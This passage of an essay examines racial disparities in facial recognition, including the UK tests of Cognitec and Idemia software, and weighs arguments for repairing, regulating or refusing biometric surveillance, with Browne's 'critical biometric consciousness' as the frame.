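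The composition of the database matters as much. The figures here omit false matches between people from different groups, which are rare. If the database holds 9,000 records from A and 1,000 from B, the false match figures are 0.9 per cent for A and 1.0 per cent for B. If it holds 5,000 from each, they are 0.5 and 4.9 per cent. A police force that arrests members of group B out of proportion to their numbers therefore exposes them to more false matches, even if the software stays the same. This cause is closer to Browne's subject than to the engineers', because it comes from police practice and not from the camera or training set.

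NIST notes that the formula does not fit a significant minority of search algorithms, which do not simply compare the face with each record in turn. Some of these keep the false match rate roughly constant as the database grows, and Grother and colleagues found several whose differences between groups were too small to detect.

### The British police database

In December 2025 the British government published a test of facial recognition software from the German company Cognitec that police were using. Police forces make about 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, in which researchers searched for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, among about 180,000 custody photographs.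 The database had about 30,000 photographs for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups, so an unbalanced database can't explain the results.

When the volunteer was on file, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It failed to process only one photograph, of a Black man. Failing to detect dark faces, which was the problem at the kiosk, was therefore not the problem here.

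When volunteers were not on file, at a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a wrong person in 0.04 per cent of searches for White volunteers, 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers. At 0.9 it returned no false matches, but it missed 13 per cent of true matches for Black volunteers, 9 per cent for White volunteers and 2 per cent for Asian volunteers. The Home Office said that the police's setting found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. Based on the laboratory's figures, that implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the racial gap in false matches is large.

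The laboratory then ran the same photographs through the intended replacement, a program from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the program made no errors for any group. The researchers had to lower the threshold below that range to produce false matches. The table compares the two programs at settings with similar overall rates.

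| Volunteers not on file | Wrong person returned, Cognitec (threshold 0.8) | Wrong person returned, Idemia (threshold 2212) |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |

This comes close to an experiment on the cause, because the faces, lighting and sensors were the same and only the software changed. The rate for Black volunteers fell from more than 100 times the White rate to less than twice, and the laboratory did not find the remaining difference statistically significant. Black men had fewer false matches than Asian men with both programs, and fewer than White men with Idemia's. Each row covers only 45 to 86 people, so the smaller differences mean little, but dark skin alone cannot produce this pattern.

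False non-matches followed a different pattern, with both programs missing Black volunteers most often and Asian volunteers least often at very strict thresholds. The two programs might share this pattern because of the photographs, most of which the researchers took in uncontrolled light, or because both companies' training data had similar gaps. With Idemia's program, the difference between Black and White volunteers is small enough to be due to chance.

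Idemia's perfect score also calls for some caution, because the photographs were large, sharp and mostly taken from the front, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras, and the real database is about a hundred times bigger. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) has since announced that, in NIST's latest results, its identification errors in a search of visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 per cent from its 2025 entry.

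Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when 5.9 was current, and that the company says its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The engineers' account explains how the errors arose, but not why the police kept a setting that produced them.

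### Whiteness, or the faces that developers had

The regional pattern that Phillips and colleagues found in 2011 was still visible in 2019. Grother and colleagues found that several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. NIST quoted Grother as calling the results from Asian developers "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data could make outcomes fairer.

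The standard therefore seems to be whichever population was in the developers' photographs. In Europe and North America that population was mostly white, so Browne's term fits the software she was writing about. "Lightness" suits cameras, but Browne's term works better for false matches, because light-skinned East Asian people were among those whom Western software most often confused with one another.

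This explanation is still partly a guess. A developer's country only roughly indicates whose photographs the developer used, and NIST tested finished algorithms without retraining any. A better experiment would be to train one network several times, changing only the mix of faces.

Some software works well for East Asian people because large companies in China train it on East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues describe no comparable set of algorithms that works best for West Africans, who had some of the highest false match rates in their test. A weaker version of Browne's claim still holds. The standard need not be white, but it depends on which populations companies with money and photographs have chosen to build for.

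## Whether biometric systems should be repaired or refused

Companies choose the faces their software learns from, so they could choose a wider range. Many engineers and campaigners ask for this. Other writers, some of whom cite Browne, say Black people should not help police cameras recognise them at all. Police forces and governments say they can use the technology fairly if they follow rules.

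### Varied data and public tests

Joy Buolamwini, whose face went undetected until she wore a white mask, founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against such failures. In written testimony to the US Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) argued that these failures harm people in policing, housing, employment and access to government services. The case for repair is that if researchers measure errors separately by skin tone and sex and publish the results with the companies' names, the companies will have a reason to improve. This has worked at least once. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the systems of the three companies that Gender Shades had named, all three systems made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

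Besides asking Congress for better software, Buolamwini asked it to halt police adoption of face recognition until rules were in place. She warned that accuracy has its own dangers, because software that can determine skin type can help police single people out. She cited a report in The Intercept that IBM had used New York police camera footage to develop a tool for searching video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair.

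IBM also made one of the best-known attempts at repair. In early 2019 it released Diversity in Faces, a collection of more than a million photographs from the sharing site Flickr, with a smaller set of 36,000 to help developers find bias in their systems. IBM's researchers described each face under ten headings, including skin colour, age, gender, symmetry and the proportions of the features.

Heynen, in *Biometric Aesthetics*, argues that IBM's project repeats a mistake made by the nineteenth-century eugenicist Francis Galton, who overlaid portraits of people he had already sorted into types and then treated the blended face as a discovery about the type. In Heynen's account of the project, people label faces with categories they already hold, software learns the categories from the labels, and race then looks like something the software has found in the face. He quotes the IBM researchers'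 remark that "skin color alone is not a strong predictor of race" and that facial proportions matter too. He thinks IBM's dataset is better than one made of celebrities' faces, but he rejects reform as a goal.

The circularity is a serious objection to software that sorts people by race, but a weaker one to tests. Cook and colleagues had to measure volunteers' skin to find the kiosk's fault, but they did not give the kiosk any racial categories. Heynen is right, though, that a developer could use IBM's labels either to test a system or to train another one to sort faces. IBM had apparently already built a product that sorted faces.

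Collecting more varied photographs can also do harm. AI Now Institute describes how people gathering face scans in Los Angeles and Atlanta approached Black homeless people and paid them with five-dollar Starbucks gift cards. It calls this "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for bringing people into a programme that harms them more than it helps. When Google reportedly sought out people with dark skin to improve its face recognition, the activist Malkia Cyril objected to both the method and the aim, saying in MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition* that nobody should be trying to make such an invasive system easier to use against people of colour.

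### Equal accuracy and unequal scanning

Making biometric software equally accurate for every group doesn't, on its own, equalize how often each group is wrongly flagged. In an invented example, groups A and B have 10,000 members each, and police cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. For both groups, the software wrongly flags an innocent person once in 10,000 scans. The police put most of their cameras where group B lives, so in a year they scan each member of A twice and each member of B ten times. This produces about two false flags a year in group A and ten in group B.

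| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans in a year | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected false alerts, at 1 in 10,000 scans | 2 | 10 |
| Expected false alerts, at 1 in 100,000 scans | 0.2 | 1 |

Group B gets five times as many false alerts as group A, although a test of the software would find no difference between the groups. Making the software ten times as accurate would leave that ratio unchanged, but it would still help group B more, sparing it nine false alerts a year and group A fewer than two. Opponents of repair are therefore wrong if they think accuracy makes no difference to the people police watch most. But to remove the gap, the police would have to move the cameras, or the developers would have to make the software five times as accurate for group B as for group A.

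The extra scans also produce more correct alerts. Even if both groups contain the same number of wanted people, the police will probably catch more of the ones in group B, and they may then cite those arrests as a reason to keep the cameras where they are.

### The case against being recognised

Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn who wants to abolish police and prisons, made the best-known argument for refusal in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017). He sympathises with Buolamwini over the mask and supports her group's goals "abstractly", but asks who would gain from software that identifies Black people reliably. He points out that half of American adults were in a police face recognition database, and that Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray died in police custody. He sees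 no reason for Black people to want such systems to recognise them as long as the police control them. He suggests campaigning for a ban on police use and developing ways to fool the software, such as glasses that hide the wearer's face from cameras.

Zoé Samudzi, drawing on Browne, made a similar argument in a 2019 Daily Beast article, *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. She responds to the reformers' best point, that better software would mean fewer wrongful arrests, by doubting that American police try hard to arrest the right person. They regularly stop Black people for "fitting the description", which treats them as interchangeable. She argues that a more accurate program would make that system more efficient without changing its purpose.

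Her most telling evidence is the Polaroid ID-2, a camera that the government of apartheid South Africa used to photograph Black people for the passbooks that controlled their movements. It had a button that made the flash 42 per cent brighter for dark skin. This repair succeeded in giving dark faces the light they didn't get from ordinary equipment, and it served the pass laws by making the passbooks more useful to the police. Some people think Polaroid had other customers in mind, but the photographs had this effect whatever the company intended.

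Both writers weaken their case when they suggest that bad software hides people. Failing to recognize a face may help someone the police are looking for, but a false match puts an innocent person at risk, and false matches were the Cognitec program's main fault in the British test. Hassein hopes for "some temporary advantages" from staying partly obscure, but a program that errs mainly through false matches doesn't provide any. His demand for a ban doesn't depend on this hope and is stronger without it.

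The artist Dennis Delgado is less sure what to recommend. For *The Dark Database* (Delgado, 2021), he ran an open-source face detector on four films by Black directors, including *Do the Right Thing* and *Black Panther*, and blended all the faces it found in each film into one portrait. The portraits are blurred and unrecognisable. The detector also mistook lettering in one film's opening titles for faces. This is weak as measurement, because he did not count the faces the detector missed or run it on comparable films with white casts. Delgado uses the portraits to ask what recognition is worth. He describes a "double bind" in which people whom a system can't recognise may be treated as unknown and threatening, while people it does recognise may still meet violence or discrimination. He says the work offers no simple solution.

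### People who need the machine to work

Refusal is easiest to defend when the police are searching for someone, and harder when a person has asked to be recognised. An asylum seeker whose photograph CBP One rejected was no freer from surveillance and had to wait longer in a dangerous city. Hassein himself mentions an automated passport check that registered an Asian applicant's open eyes as closed. The man wanted the passport, and the error did not help him.

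Wages can depend on these checks too. A notice collected in *Data, Tech & Black Communities* announces a legal action by a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange over Uber's use of face recognition to check drivers' identities. One of the workers they supported was Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier. Uber closed his account after its software repeatedly failed to match his selfies. He got the account back, and in 2024 Uber paid him to settle his discrimination claim. According to Din and Magnet, people can also lose food and housing when a scanner can't identify them.

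Refusers can fairly reply that nobody should have to pass a face scan to work or seek asylum. A clerk who can inspect documents would have helped these people as much as a better camera, and would also help those whose faces no camera reads well. But this works only if the institution keeps enough clerks. Where it has replaced them with an app, leaving the app broken harms applicants, who need it repaired while they campaign for the alternative.

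### Permitted use and its rules

Police forces usually defend face recognition as a faster way to do what officers have always done, which is compare a face with a photograph. The software suggests a person, and an officer decides what to do. The Metropolitan Police scans crowds in London for people on watchlists. In September 2025 it reported that a year of scanning had led to 962 arrests, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Samudzi had cited a figure of 98.1 per cent for false identifications in the force's earlier trials, meaning the share of alerts that were wrong. Since the 962 arrests followed correct alerts, the comparable share had fallen to about 1 per cent or less.

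Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases is a small sample, but a share that large needs explaining. The software may misidentify Black faces more often, the force may have sent its cameras to areas where more Black people live, or the watchlists may have contained more Black people. To separate these causes, the force would have to publish the ethnic make-up of the crowds and the watchlists along with the errors.

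British law already places some duties on police who use face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. Britain still had no statute specifically for the technology when the government opened a consultation on one in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

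In the United States, the government's case rests partly on *Maryland v. King* (2013), a decision discussed in Inquest's *From the Branding Iron to Digital Faceprints*. The Supreme Court allowed police to collect DNA by swabbing the cheeks of people arrested for serious crimes. Justice Anthony Kennedy compared the swab to taking fingerprints or a photograph, and found it a minor intrusion compared with the state's interest in identifying people in custody. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the police already knew who Alonzo King was and wanted his DNA to investigate other crimes. Inquest, a magazine that opposes mass incarceration, warns that a face scan may seem even less intrusive because nobody has to touch the person.

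It also describes a video from Aurora, Illinois, in which masked Border Patrol agents stop a sixteen-year-old on a bicycle. He tells them he is a citizen and has only a school identity card. One agent asks another, "Can you do facial?", and they photograph his face. A rule about the software's accuracy would not have protected him from the stop, because the agents stopped him before they used any software. In *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025), the Supreme Court temporarily lifted a lower court's restrictions on immigration stops that relied on such things as apparent ethnicity, language and type of work. Inquest reads this as permission for racial profiling. The order did not concern face recognition, but it affects whom agents are likely to stop and photograph.

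### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at his home in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They had run a still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned his driving licence photograph. They then showed that photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

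Williams was arrested after the system, which had him on file, wrongly matched him with a stranger's face in the video. This was closer to the opposite of the failure Delgado blames for the arrest, in which software does not recognise and enrol dark-skinned people. A failure to enrol Williams would have kept him out of the search.

The arrest also shows why human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Face recognition returns people who resemble the suspect. If police put one of them in a line-up, a witness may well choose that person because of that resemblance, so the witness's choice adds little independent evidence. In June 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They must first find other evidence linking the person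 to the crime. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which police used the technology to get arrest warrants.

These rules address the mistake that put Williams in jail, and they would have been needed even with better software. But they came more than four years after his arrest, and only because he sued. They also let the police search for anyone they like. In *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing*, Wildgen interviews Tawana Petty, a Detroit organiser who wants an entirely different approach to community safety.

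### Where Browne stands

In her 2010 article, Browne proposes a "critical biometric consciousness". According to Knowt, it has three parts: informed public debate about biometrics, accountability for the states and companies that use them, and recognition of rights over one's own body data as human rights. All three are compatible with regulated use, and accountability makes little sense unless someone is still running the systems. Yet in the article's abstract, Browne says she wants to make space for "refusals", by which she means refusals of epidermal thinking. Someone could reject that thinking and still want an accurate passport gate, or could decide that the gate will always encourage it.

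*Dark Matters* gives more attention to resistance. The engineer Steve Mann coined "sousveillance" for watching from below, as when George Holliday filmed Los Angeles police beating Rodney King in 1991. In *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters*, Browne uses "dark sousveillance" for the ways people evaded surveillance under slavery, turned its tools against the watchers, and imagined living without it. Enslaved people stretched ropes across bridges to trip the patrols' horses and sang warnings that a patrol was near. Ellen Craft escaped in 1848 by posing as a white man who owned her husband. White people could also take part, as the abolitionist Theodore Parker did in 1851 when he distributed a handbill warning Black Bostonians about slave catchers.

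Some of these tactics resemble Hassein's glasses, but others depended on being recorded. A person with a forged pass wanted the patroller to read and believe it. People who wanted a place in the *Book of Negroes* had to argue for it before arbitrators at Fraunces Tavern in New York, against owners who claimed them as property. Greene notes that those who failed were, in Browne's phrase, "put on a no-sail list", and that the British kept them in the city or handed them back. Browne's history therefore counts against any general rule that people under surveillance should stay out of the records, since the same person might hide from a patrol and later seek out a clerk.

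The book's closing pages return to cameras that "can't see black people". There, as quoted in *Black sousveillance against ‘prototypical whiteness’*, Browne writes of "possibilities for fugitive acts of escape" when blackness enters the frame. This suggests that people can benefit when a machine fails to detect them, which is close to Samudzi's view. But Browne does not tell engineers to leave the failure unfixed, and her demand for accountability would be odd if she wanted them to.

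Her later public statements are mostly about art. In *Dark Matters*, a piece in the magazine Canadian Art that shares its title with her book, Browne (2020) praises artists such as Sadie Barnette and Sondra Perry for "looking back, talking back" at surveillance and for showing art's "emancipatory possibilities". The summary of her lecture *Acrylic, metal, blue and a means of preparation*, for Microsoft's series on race and technology, refers to imagining and living Black life "beyond the surveillance state". That language leans towards refusal. Inquest goes further and treats critical biometric consciousness as groundwork for abolishing these technologies. Browne's texts allow that reading but don't require it, because they do not choose between repairing, regulating and abolishing biometric systems. They also give no test for which systems a society should keep.
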